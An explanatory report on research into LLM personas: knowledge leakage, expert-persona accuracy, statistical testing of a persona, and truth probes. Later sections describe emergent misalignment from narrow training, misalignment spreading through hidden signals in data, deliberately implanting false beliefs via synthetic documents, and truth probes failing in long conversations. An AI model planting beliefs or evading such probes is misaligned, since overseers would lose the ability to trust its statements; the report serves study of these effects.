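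### Characters who know too much

Models often fail the second standard by giving a character knowledge it couldn't have, which researchers call character hallucination. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee et al., 2024) tested this with 14 characters from four series of novels, each placed at specific points in their story. For example, a model might play Harry Potter in his first year at school and be asked who his wife is. The prompt included an instruction not to mention later events, but GPT-4o kept to the character's knowledge on only 46% of questions about the future. It scored 90% on questions about events the character had taken part in.

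Letting GPT-4 Turbo search the novels without restriction lowered its score on future events from 46.5% to 33.5%, while limiting the search to earlier events raised it to 50%. A deployer who gives a Darwin character a searchable library should therefore filter it by date, though the filter won't remove what the model already knows. A separate checking step worked much better. The model first worked out when the event in the question took place, and if it was later than the character's point in the story, the software added an instruction not to answer. This raised GPT-4o's score on future events to 94.5%, but its score on events the character had lived through fell from 90% to 83% because the check sometimes got their timing wrong.

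Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, tested whether models break these limits because they fail to recognise them. They had six models play 40 real and fictional characters. For example, they asked models playing Shakespeare whether he knew Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*, and the right answer was no. In a separate run they asked who had taught her to play chess, and the right choice of five was that he couldn't answer.

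All six models more often broke a limit they had recognised than one they had missed. How often they did so depended heavily on the subject. When playing Shakespeare, GPT-4o recognised the limit on modern concepts such as smartphones and then broke it in 65% of cases, compared with 4.5% for the newer GPT-5.5. With people and characters from outside Shakespeare's world, such as in trivia questions about a television series, GPT-5.5 did worse, at 87.8% compared with 78% for GPT-4o.

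Han and colleagues conclude that models mostly fail to hold back facts they know. Their counts support this for GPT-5.5, which picked the true answer in 519 of the 643 cases where it broke a recognised limit on outside people and characters. GPT-4o did so in only 60 of about 570 cases, and usually chose an answer that was neither true nor in character. The multiple-choice format may have encouraged the models to treat the questions as a quiz, so the rates in ordinary conversation could be quite different. Even so, asking a model playing Darwin how many strands DNA has is more likely to reveal knowledge he shouldn't have than asking whether he has heard of DNA.

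The same behaviour can reduce accuracy by the first standard. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them about US presidents. Without a role, the models answered every question correctly. In character, Llama 3.1 8B declined only 18.7% of questions about presidents who took office after the character's death, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined only 9.6%. Llama sometimes declined and answered in the same reply. When it played Marie Curie, the character said she didn't know who the 46th president was, then asked her husband, who told her it was Joe Biden.

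Accuracy also fell on the questions the models did answer, to about 92% for Llama, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano, although it barely changed for Claude. Bai and colleagues also found a drop when the models played living people, who could be expected to know the answers, so the characters being dead doesn't explain the whole drop. These are small or older models, but the result shows that a role can make a model miss questions it otherwise gets right, even when the prompt doesn't ask for wrong answers.

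Bai and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious how a dead character should respond to questions about the present, since some users would prefer a Darwin who answers everything. They found that models were more consistent when the prompt stated the expected behaviour more explicitly, so a deployer should specify it there instead of leaving the model to infer it.

### Does calling the model an expert help?

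Many people begin a prompt with "You are an expert in...", hoping for a more accurate answer. An early and much-cited paper, *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023), supported this. Kong and colleagues assigned the model a role and had it respond to that role before they asked the question. On most of twelve reasoning benchmarks, this beat both a plain prompt and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some roles were unusual, such as the coin in a task about coin flips.

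Gupta and colleagues, in *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), gave four models 19 personas from different demographic groups and tested them on 24 datasets. Some group identities made the models reason worse on the same questions. Sometimes a model declined to answer because of the persona, but in other cases it got more answers wrong, which a reader could detect only by comparing scores. Prompts designed to prevent the bias had too little effect. When researchers simulate survey respondents, a difference between simulated groups may therefore come from the model's stereotypes about who is good at reasoning.

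In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested nine open models in 162 roles, from lawyer to grandmother. The models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with having no role, and some reduced it. Roles that matched the subject did only slightly better than roles that didn't.

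Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, asked what a persona ought to do to performance and then measured whether it did. If M(p) is a model's accuracy on a task with persona p, and M(∅) is its accuracy with no persona, then the advantage of the persona is

Adv(p) = M(p) − M(∅)

Playing an expert in the subject should raise a model's accuracy or leave it unchanged, and an irrelevant detail, such as a name or favourite colour, should have no effect. Researchers tested nine open models on 21,575 questions with checkable answers, drawn from 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the type of expert, an expert persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did better on 37% of tasks when it played an expert whose field the researchers had matched to each question. But a very narrow expert persona made Gemma 2 27B worse on 22%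 of tasks, twice as many as it improved.

Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, did more harm. Adding one changed performance significantly in 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. This measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it takes the worst result from twelve names or six colours, and one of twelve names will usually score below the baseline by chance. But the researchers still found a significant drop when they averaged over all the names and colours. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details helped only the largest ones.

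They also expected a persona with less education to do worse, which is an application of the second standard. The largest Llama and Gemma models often met this expectation. If a company gives its homework helper a backstory as a school dropout, the helper might therefore be less accurate, but by this standard the model would be working properly.

### What studies from 2026 found

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six open models with expert personas of different lengths. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, a small Mistral model correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but got it wrong when told to be a mathematics expert. Expert personas did improve scores for writing and for extracting information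 from text. A safety-monitoring persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that persona text puts the model into an instruction-following mode that makes it somewhat worse at recalling facts. They didn't test this explanation directly, but the lower accuracy with longer personas should concern deployers, whose descriptions are often much longer than one line.

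Expert personas can make answers look better without making them more accurate. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions, and an LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. When the software picked the most suitable of 38 expert roles for each question, the average score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92. Clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy went from 4.05 to 4.01. A reader who judges by depth would probably trust the expert's answers more, even though they scored no higher for accuracy.

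*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers the most current models, eight in all, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers took requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned a role, and compared each with a version that left the role out. With a role, every model except Claude gave answers with more expert depth, although the gain for one was tiny. All eight became worse at obeying explicit rules such as word limits, by 17 to 30 percentage points.

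The effect of a role on factual correctness is unclear. With the main judge, correctness rose by 4.5 points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.6 for Claude, but the overall direction changed when the researchers used judges from other companies. Answers with a role also tended to contain more specific details that nothing in the conversation supported, such as statistics and names of institutions, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. Most likely, a role leads the model to write longer answers, which have more room for invented details.

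Ji and colleagues also cite *Playing Pretend*, a late-2025 report in which Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School conclude that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. But *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports that adding a role to a request for step-by-step reasoning improved results across tasks and model sizes. Replacing "expert" with "amateur", or leaving the word out, lowered accuracy.

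### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they test different tasks. A role can't add a fact that the network never learned, so there is little reason to expect it to help with questions that test recall. It may help more with problems that take several steps, because it can change how the model works through them. Kong and colleagues thought their role prompts helped because the prompts led the model to reason in steps without being told to.

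If so, the benefit should shrink in newer models, many of which already reason before answering. Hu and colleagues report results consistent with this in two models trained on another model's reasoning. Every persona, whatever its field, improved the models' scores on reasoning, coding and science. A matching expert did no better than a random one, which suggests that the improvement came from the extra text rather than the expertise.

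Researchers also choose personas differently. Assigning "an expert in history" to every history question is a different treatment from assigning "an expert in Minoan civilization" to a question about Crete. Any change of wording can alter a model's answers, so a difference in results between two personas may come from the wording rather than the characters. To measure this, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) used paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as control personas. If results vary as much among the paraphrases as between a doctor and a plumber persona, the role itself explains very little of the variation.

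Choosing the best persona after seeing the answers produces misleading results. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly when they counted only the best persona's answer to each question. But their methods for predicting that persona in advance often did no better than picking one at random.

Choosing the best persona for each question after scoring the answers can greatly inflate accuracy. Suppose a model always answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and picks at random from four options on the other 200. It will get about 50 of those right, for an accuracy of 85%. If ten personas answer the same 800 correctly and pick independently at random on the rest, the chance that at least one of them gets a given question right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Choosing the best persona for each question would then give about 989 correct answers, or 98.9%, even though each persona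 alone would average 85%. Real personas don't guess independently, so the inflation would be smaller. A fair test uses one set of questions to choose the persona and another to measure its accuracy.

Telling most current models that they are experts is a poor way to get more accurate facts, though it may be a good way to get a more detailed answer. These studies can't establish how a particular character will affect a particular model, but that is fairly easy to test.

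### A test for one persona

Nell's deployer would start by collecting questions that callers really ask and that have definite answers, such as what a rabbit vaccination costs or how long a cat should go without food before an operation. Some should come from the practice's own information and others from general knowledge. The deployer then puts every question to several versions of the same model:

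- the practice's facts and rules, with no character
- the same facts and rules, with Nell's full description
- the same facts and rules, with an irrelevant character of the same length, such as a retired tram driver who likes green
- the facts and rules alone, in slightly different words

Every version has to contain the same facts and rules. If the version without a character also lacks the price list, the test will measure the effect of the price list. The tram driver version shows whether any loss of accuracy comes from Nell in particular or from adding any character, and the reworded version shows how much the scores move when only the wording changes.

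The deployer should ask each question several times, at the same temperature setting callers will get. As in the drift tests, each attempt goes to a fresh copy of the model, sometimes after a long conversation, and the marker doesn't know which version answered.

A test needs to measure both how often the model answers and how often it is right, because a character can change both. Suppose that without a character the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, while as Nell it answers 72 correctly, 8 incorrectly and declines 20. Its accuracy over all the questions has fallen from 80% to 72%, but its accuracy on the questions it answers has risen from 80% to 90%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the consequences of declining, since it is sensible to decline to guess a drug dose but a fault to decline to give the opening hours.

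The 90% may also overstate Nell's accuracy, because she might have declined the hardest questions. The deployer should compare the versions on the questions that both answered. Bai and colleagues found that some replies both decline and answer, so the marker should record refusals and answers separately.

Testers should score confidence separately from accuracy, because a character may sound sure of itself regardless of what it knows. The tester can ask for a probability with each answer and calculate the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.81, and one given with 60% confidence has a squared error of 0.36. But the model also states the probability in character, and one playing a swaggering surgeon might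 say 99% every time. A second marker, who doesn't know which answers are correct, should therefore rate how certain the wording sounds.

Questions about the limits of the character's knowledge belong in a separate test with its own answer key. If the deployer mixed them into the accuracy test, a model playing Darwin would lose a mark for not knowing about DNA, or gain one for breaking character.

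### How large a difference has to be

If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that proportion is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary if someone repeated the test with different questions of the same kind. At 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the deployer tests Nell on one set of 1,000 questions and the version without a character on another, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or about 1.8 points.

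Suppose Nell scores two points lower. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.5, so the test doesn't establish whether the character lowers or raises accuracy.

Using the same questions for both versions usually helps a great deal, because questions that both get right, or both get wrong, no longer add noise. Only the answers that change matter. If b questions go from right to wrong when the model plays Nell, and c go from wrong to right, the change in accuracy is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

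SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

These examples all have 1,000 questions and the same two-point loss:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 0.7 | −3.4 to −0.6 |
| 110 | 90 | 1.4 | −4.8 to +0.8 |
| 170 | 150 | 1.8 | −5.5 to +1.5 |

In the first row, the persona changed few answers and most of the changes were for the worse, so the loss is probably real. In the last row, the two versions agree no more often than two unrelated models with the same accuracy would, so pairing their answers gives no extra precision. Reporting only "80% against 78%" hides the difference between these cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends reporting the paired difference and its standard error.

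The same reasoning gives the number of questions a test needs. If d is the share of answers that change and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, about 7.84d/δ² questions give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a two-point difference takes about 980 questions when 5% of answers change and about 3,900 when 20% change. With only 200 questions, a vet's practice could reliably detect a loss of about 4.4 points or more if 5% of answers changed. If it found no significant difference, it should report that limit instead of saying the persona had no effect.

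Repeated samples reduce the noise from the random choice of words, but they don't replace more questions. If the tester asks 1,000 questions ten times each and treats the results as 10,000 separate answers, the standard error at 80% accuracy appears to be 0.4 points. But if the model gives the same answer to a question every time, the nine extra samples add nothing, and the standard error is still 1.3 points. The proper method is to average each version's samples for each question, subtract one version's average from the other's, and calculate the standard error from those 1,000 differences. According to *evalci* (2026), a tool for comparing such results, properly calculated standard errors can be more than three times those that people usually report. Related questions, such as five wordings of one question about rabbit vaccinations, should also count as a group.

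Testing many personas also raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 personas have no effect and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of personas, so that each of the 20 is tested at the 0.25% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 shared questions and recommends combining a correction of this kind with pairing.

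The deployer can also check the test itself by running the version without a character twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test, in which the true difference is zero. If the two identical versions differ by two points, a two-point loss for Nell isn't evidence that the character lowered accuracy. The same paper also sets in advance the largest difference that counts as no difference. For Nell, the deployer might accept a loss of up to two points and approve her only if the whole 95% interval lies above −2. None of the three results in the table would pass, including the two that aren't statistically significant.

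## Testing whether the model believes what its character says

When a model playing Darwin says that gemmules carry inherited traits, an accuracy test marks the answer wrong but can't show whether the model still represents the claim as false while writing it. If it does, the model should give the correct answer when asked outside the role, and software that reads activations could flag the false claim. If the role has instead changed what the model represents as true, a deployer couldn't rely on either of these.

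Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model believes what its character says, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B. Ordinary role-play barely changed the model's internal measure of truth, but some kinds of training changed it more.

### False claims that Darwin would have made

The 15 main personas were ten real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements that are false today but that the person would probably have believed. One of the statements for Darwin was that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Claude also wrote 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. For Darwin, a claim that whales breathe through gills would fit this second list.

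If playing Darwin gives the model Darwin's beliefs, the first list should start to look true to the model while the second still looks false. If both lists look more true, the role has only made the model more likely to treat any statement as true.

The researchers created personas in four ways. Two of them, the system prompt and fine-tuning, produced the right identity in at least 98% of answers. Even 32 example exchanges did so only half the time, and never for some obscure figures. A small effect from examples is therefore weak evidence about role-play, because the examples often failed to establish the persona.

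The fine-tuning data taught the model more about the character's voice than his science. All 15 personas answered the same questions, such as "Who are you?" and one about smells that bring back a place. The experiment therefore tests whether a model that takes on Darwin's identity also picks up his mistakes without being taught each one.

### From activations to a truth score

The truth probe is a logistic regression. It takes the activations h at a statement's last token and calculates

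s = w · h + b

Training chooses w and b so that 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is close to 1 for known true statements and close to 0 for known false ones. To score a new statement, the researchers put it in a user message, and the model doesn't have to reply.

Fine-tuning can shift all of a model's activations, or turn the direction that separates true from false, so raw scores from two versions of a model aren't comparable. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model and put the scores on a common scale:

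z = (s − F) / (T − F)

F is the average raw score of the known false statements and T that of the known true ones, so after calibration false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Suppose, with invented raw scores, that F is −4 and T is 6 in the original model, and the aether claim scores −0.2. Its calibrated score is 3.8/10 = 0.38. After fine-tuning, F is −2, T is 6 and the claim scores 1.44, so its calibrated score is 3.44/8 = 0.43. The raw score rose by 1.64, but most of that came from a general shift in the scores of false statements. The calibrated score rose by only 0.05, and the paper calls this rise lift.

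### Standing by a claim and reasoning from it

Two further tests use only the model's written output. In the challenge test, the researchers inserted the false claim into the conversation as the model's own reply, then had the user say that many experts disagree and ask whether the model was sure. An LLM judge decided whether the model stood by the claim. In the other test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. After the aether statement, for example, the user might ask whether light could cross a space without aether.

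The characters' modesty does not seem to be enough to explain why the models retracted claims, although Darwin's prompt did describe him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. The fine-tuned personas stood by 64.9% of claims that were true both in their own time and today, but 14.2% of the falsehoods they would have believed, and modesty alone should have affected both. The models also often retracted a claim while still speaking in character.

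These are the main results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Change in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | +0.05, to 0.43 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12, relative to matched falsehoods | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28, on claims denying or praising atrocities | 56%, on claims of all kinds | 82%, on claims of all kinds |

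A score of 0.43 is below the midpoint and far below the 0.86 for statements that were true in both periods. Subtracting the lift gives a starting score of about 0.38. Darwin's mistakes therefore scored well above the average falsehood before anyone assigned a role, probably because they sound plausible and respectable books once stated them as fact.

The 0.12 for character training isn't directly comparable with the 0.05, because it measures how much more the character's own falsehoods rose than the matched falsehoods did. It also comes from layer 30, where the researchers found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted text. At layer 56, where the probe did work, the same comparison gives 0.20 for character training and −0.03 for ordinary fine-tuning, so character training still had the larger effect.

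The difference of 0.20 depends on the calibration. It falls to 0.04 with the original model's probe and scale, and rises to 0.39 with the original direction and a new scale. All three figures are positive, so some shift towards the character's beliefs is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

Character training also made the models deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. A museum that trained a Darwin character this way should therefore expect it to contradict modern biology, not just lack knowledge of it.

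### How a character can shield its own mistakes

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a "protection gap", which is much larger than the lifts and easy to misread. It compares how two sets of raw scores change when the model takes on the persona:

gap = (change in falsehoods the character believed) − (change in falsehoods it rejected)

Suppose both kinds of falsehood score −1.0 before the researchers assign the persona. Afterwards, the aether claim, which is the persona's own mistake, scores −1.4, and the whale claim scores −2.3. The changes are −0.4 and −1.3, so the gap is +0.9. The gap is positive because the aether claim fell less than the whale claim, but both now score as less true than before, so the persona has not moved its own mistake any closer to the true statements.

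The real gaps at layer 56 were 0.86 for a system prompt, 0.93 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.46 for examples and 0.56 for character training. These figures aren't on the calibrated scale, so a gap of 0.93 doesn't mean a claim went 93% of the way from false to true. Ordinary fine-tuning had the largest gap but a lift of only 0.05.

A role could produce this pattern without changing any belief. A sentence about the aether is less surprising in a conversation with a Victorian naturalist, and the probe may be partly responding to that lower surprise. One control supports this explanation. When the researchers gave Llama biographical facts from other historical figures, the gap was 0.67, compared with 0.88 for facts about the right person. Most of the effect of examples therefore seems to come from a historical setting rather than the particular character, although the smaller Qwen model showed no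 such effect. These figures come from layer 30, so they call for the same caution as the 0.12.

### Emergent misalignment as a comparison

Emergent misalignment produced a clearer shift. Betley and colleagues found this spread of bad behaviour after training models on insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread as broad but uneven, and reports that a model's activations before the narrow training could partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. The training data needn't contain anything visibly harmful. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned by training on number sequences from a misaligned model, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

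Sturgeon and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in Llama by training it on bad medical advice. Only 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none before training. But the training also shifted claims about history that it never mentioned. False claims denying atrocities rose by 0.29 on the calibrated scale, and claims praising the people responsible rose by 0.27, while neutral false facts rose by only 0.01.

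The behavioural results are harder to interpret. The 56% covers 390 claims in 13 categories, including neutral ones such as Paris being the capital of Germany. The model defended false claims at high rates in every category, even where the probe's reading had hardly changed. Training on confident bad advice may simply have taught it to stick to whatever false claim it had just made. The 0.28 and the 56% describe different sets of claims, and together they don't show that the model believes its claims about atrocities.

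The results also don't settle what kind of change emergent misalignment is. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that it partly reshapes the model's worldview, while role-play selects a character that the network could already produce. They cite the direction that separates true from false, which turned a long way under emergent misalignment (a cosine of 0.58 with the original) and hardly at all under persona fine-tuning (0.97). But the first figure comes from layer 56 and the second from layer 30. At layer 56, the cosine was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning and 0.40 for character training. Since character training turned the direction further than emergent misalignment did, such a turn can't be what sets emergent misalignment apart.

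*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that narrow training erodes the alignment a model already had. This could also fit the probe results. If post-training had taught the model to reject claims that deny atrocities especially firmly, losing some of that training would raise the probe's scores for those claims more than for neutral ones.

More training doesn't fully explain why emergent misalignment has a larger effect. The researchers also trained Llama to play Ada Lovelace, using as many examples as the medical-advice set contained. Her mistaken beliefs rose by 0.17 and she defended 3% of them, compared with 0.44 and 46% for a misaligned model trained in the same way. The rise in the main experiment was only 0.28 with the same number of examples, so a single training run gives only a rough estimate.

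### Implanting a belief on purpose

The behavioural tests come from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether researchers can make a model believe a chosen false fact. Its three signs of belief are that the model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it under pressure, and represents it internally as it represents things it really knows.

One of their facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. In other tests, they told the model that its training had included something false, or had a second model argue with it for four turns.

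One study compared three ways to implant a fact in Llama 3.3 70B. Editing the weights directly worked poorly. A persuasive system prompt made the model use the fact in related tasks, but the model often gave the fact up when challenged. Synthetic document fine-tuning worked best. It trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true and mixed with ordinary web pages. The model usually kept facts implanted this way when challenged, and reasoning for longer before answering didn't weaken them.

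Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. After training on a false law of gravity, the model used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues' results on the internal test seem to contradict those for role-play. A standard truth probe usually classified the false fact as true and the real one as false, both after document training and when the false fact appeared only in the prompt. But their prompts stated the false fact and argued for it, and the researchers kept the most convincing of 20 versions. Darwin's prompt gave his era and the limits of his knowledge without mentioning the aether. A prompt that argues for a claim can therefore change how a probe classifies that claim, while a prompt that describes someone who would have believed it has much less effect.

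Even when a probe classifies a falsehood as true, the model may still represent it differently from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues trained stricter probes to find any direction separating implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. These probes distinguished most implanted falsehoods and failed only on highly plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training ended.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact. After training on 10,000 facts, the model used the fact without citing the prompt in 86% of replies to simple questions about facts it hadn't seen in training, up from 9%. The original model often used the false fact too, but it almost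 always cited the prompt.

Researchers translated the model's middle-layer activations into words, instead of using a truth probe, and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". These terms were common when the original model processed a statement of the false fact, but rare in the trained model. However, the original model was reading text that the trained model had written, so it may have been reacting to a claim it wouldn't have made. The trained model also abandoned its claims under pressure more often than models trained on documents about a single fact, so an absence of internal doubt doesn't guarantee that a model will defend what it says.

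### A conversation that reversed the probe

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with shallow role-play. The researchers replayed written conversations to Gemma 3 27B as if it had taken part in them. In one, the AI discussed its own consciousness. In another, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god.

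At several points they added a yes-or-no question, supplied each answer in turn, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". If φ is the probe's score, then their margin is the sum over all questions of

φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)

If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the question contributes 3. If the scores swap, it contributes −3. A negative total means the probe now ranks the false answers as more factual.

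The researchers first checked whether the probe was only detecting the expected answer. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, a simple probe's output reversed too. So they included opposite-day conversations in the probe's training, which forced it to find a signal that matched the facts even when the expected answers changed.

Even this probe reversed during the chakra and consciousness conversations, but only on questions about the conversation's topic. Its results on general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's answers followed the same pattern. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general factual questions and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras.

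Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversal as role-play rather than a change of belief. When they scripted an argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the probe's output swung back and forth as the model took each side. When the user asked the chakra model to review its own replies and it criticised them, the output moved part of the way back. Stories had much less effect. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores on related questions barely changed, although the story contained many false claims.

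### Whether the findings conflict

Sturgeon and colleagues found that playing a character left truth scores nearly unchanged, while Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation in character could reverse them. The two studies used different models and placed the statements differently. Placement probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, because Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results when they put the statements in the model's own turn.

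The content of the context probably matters more. The chakra conversation contained the disputed claims, and the model appeared to have made them itself. Darwin's prompt and biographical examples described who he was, and his fine-tuning data mostly covered his manner and life. As with the prompts that Slocum and colleagues wrote, the model's verdict changed when its context asserted the claims being tested. The results for stories suggest that it also matters who appears to assert them.

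The measures differ as well. The margin between a true and a false answer can reverse when the false one gains a little on the true one, even if neither reaches the level of ordinary truths. Sturgeon and colleagues instead measured how far a falsehood had moved towards that level. Some of the conversation questions, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, also have less certain answers than a question about the aether.

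The two studies are therefore compatible, but each limits what can be concluded from the other. Neither a character description nor a long conversation about something else seems to change the model's general knowledge. But once a character has spent ten turns defending a false claim, a probe may no longer flag that claim as false. One test, which neither team ran, would be to have a prompted Darwin argue for gemmules over several turns and then score the claim with both measures.

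This undermines the case for deployers using a truth probe as a lie detector. The probe would be most likely to fail in long conversations where the model has committed to a false claim, which is where deployers most need it.

### What the probes might be measuring

Sturgeon and colleagues ruled out one version of the concern that their truth probe tracks likelihood or coherence. They trained a second probe to separate the falsehoods a character would endorse from those it would reject, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's, so the truth probe isn't just detecting what the character would say. It could still be detecting what is likely in text generally, and a model trained on harmful answers may assign atrocity denial a higher probability without believing it. Some claims in that experiment, such as that Hitler was a visionary leader, also mix fact with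 moral judgement, whereas the probe learned from plain factual statements.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that probes often responded to surrounding sentences that should have made no difference. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the angle between the directions that separated true from false with and without context, in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The angle was never zero, and it was larger when the context contradicted what the model had learned. A persona with false beliefs provides that kind of context, so part of any change in a truth score may occur because the probe's direction no longer separates true from false as well.

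Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for probe scores together with the two behavioural tests, and they don't claim that a model literally holds beliefs. They hoped to sharpen Chalmers's distinction between playing a role and realising it, but that would require their measurements to agree. The measurements agree somewhat in fine-tuned personas, which defended about 7% of statements with low probe scores and 27% of those with high ones. In the misaligned Llama, a statement's probe score didn't predict whether the model would defend it. When the measurements disagree, reporting each one is more informative than deciding whether the model believes the claim.

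Most of these models have 3 to 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or 2025. What happens in larger models is unknown, but the available trends suggest that the effects grow with size. The consciousness and chakra conversations had little effect in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma but reversed the probe's output in the 12- and 27-billion versions. Character training shifted truth scores more in Llama 70B than in Qwen 8B, and Slocum and colleagues found that implanting facts worked at least as well in larger models.

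Any deployer can run the behavioural tests, which need no access to activations. For a Darwin persona, the tester could collect false claims Darwin would have believed, false claims he would have rejected, and claims that are still true. After the model states one in character, the tester challenges it in one copy of the conversation and asks a question that depends on it in another. If the model abandons all three kinds of claim equally often, the test has measured how easily it gives way. If it defends Darwin's mistakes as firmly as the truths, the tester should repeat the questions without the persona text to see whether the modern answers return.

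## Judging what a model says about itself

A caller might ask Nell whether she can see last week's call, whether she ever loses patience, why she recommended an emergency visit, and whether she enjoys her job. The model samples all four answers in the same way, and they may sound equally sure. The software's logs can show whether the answer about last week's call is true, but there is no agreed test for enjoyment. Before trusting any of these answers, it makes sense to ask what evidence, apart from what the model says, could show that it is wrong.

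### What could check each kind of statement

Statements about the deployment cover things like the model's name, tools and instructions. Nell may say she is looking at the appointment book because a receptionist would have one, even if the software gives her no access to one. Paul made the opposite mistake when he denied having access to Discord in a message sent through Discord. The deployer can settle such questions by reading the configuration and the log of what the software sent to the model. A correct answer doesn't show that the model checked anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that a model may accurately call itself a transformer-based language model only because its developers trained it to say so.

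Abilities are also easy to check. Nell may claim to speak Welsh because a receptionist in Wales probably would, or deny that she can write code because receptionists usually can't. A short test in Welsh or Python shows whether the claim is true.

If Nell says she is patient, she may only be repeating her system prompt. Checking a trait like this takes many conversations, including some with frustrating callers.

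A model's stated reasons are harder to check, because it can write a plausible one after the fact. *Latent Introspection* (2026) notes earlier work in which a biasing feature of the prompt produced models' answers, but the models invented other explanations. Suppose Nell says she recommended an emergency visit because the dog was struggling to breathe. The tester can delete that detail and regenerate the recommendation several times. If she stops recommending the visit, the detail mattered. If she still recommends it, she may have had another sufficient reason, so the tester should also remove the other symptoms one at a time.

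Researchers can compare a model's stated preference with what it chooses when given options. Claims about experience are harder to check, because researchers don't agree on which physical or computational processes would be enough to produce it.

### Personality questionnaires

Many researchers have given models human personality questionnaires. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scores predict behaviour. Twelve post-trained models answered questions about five standard personality traits and self-control, then did tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, winning points for good cards and losing them for bad ones. In another, the model answered a moral dilemma. The researchers then presented the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

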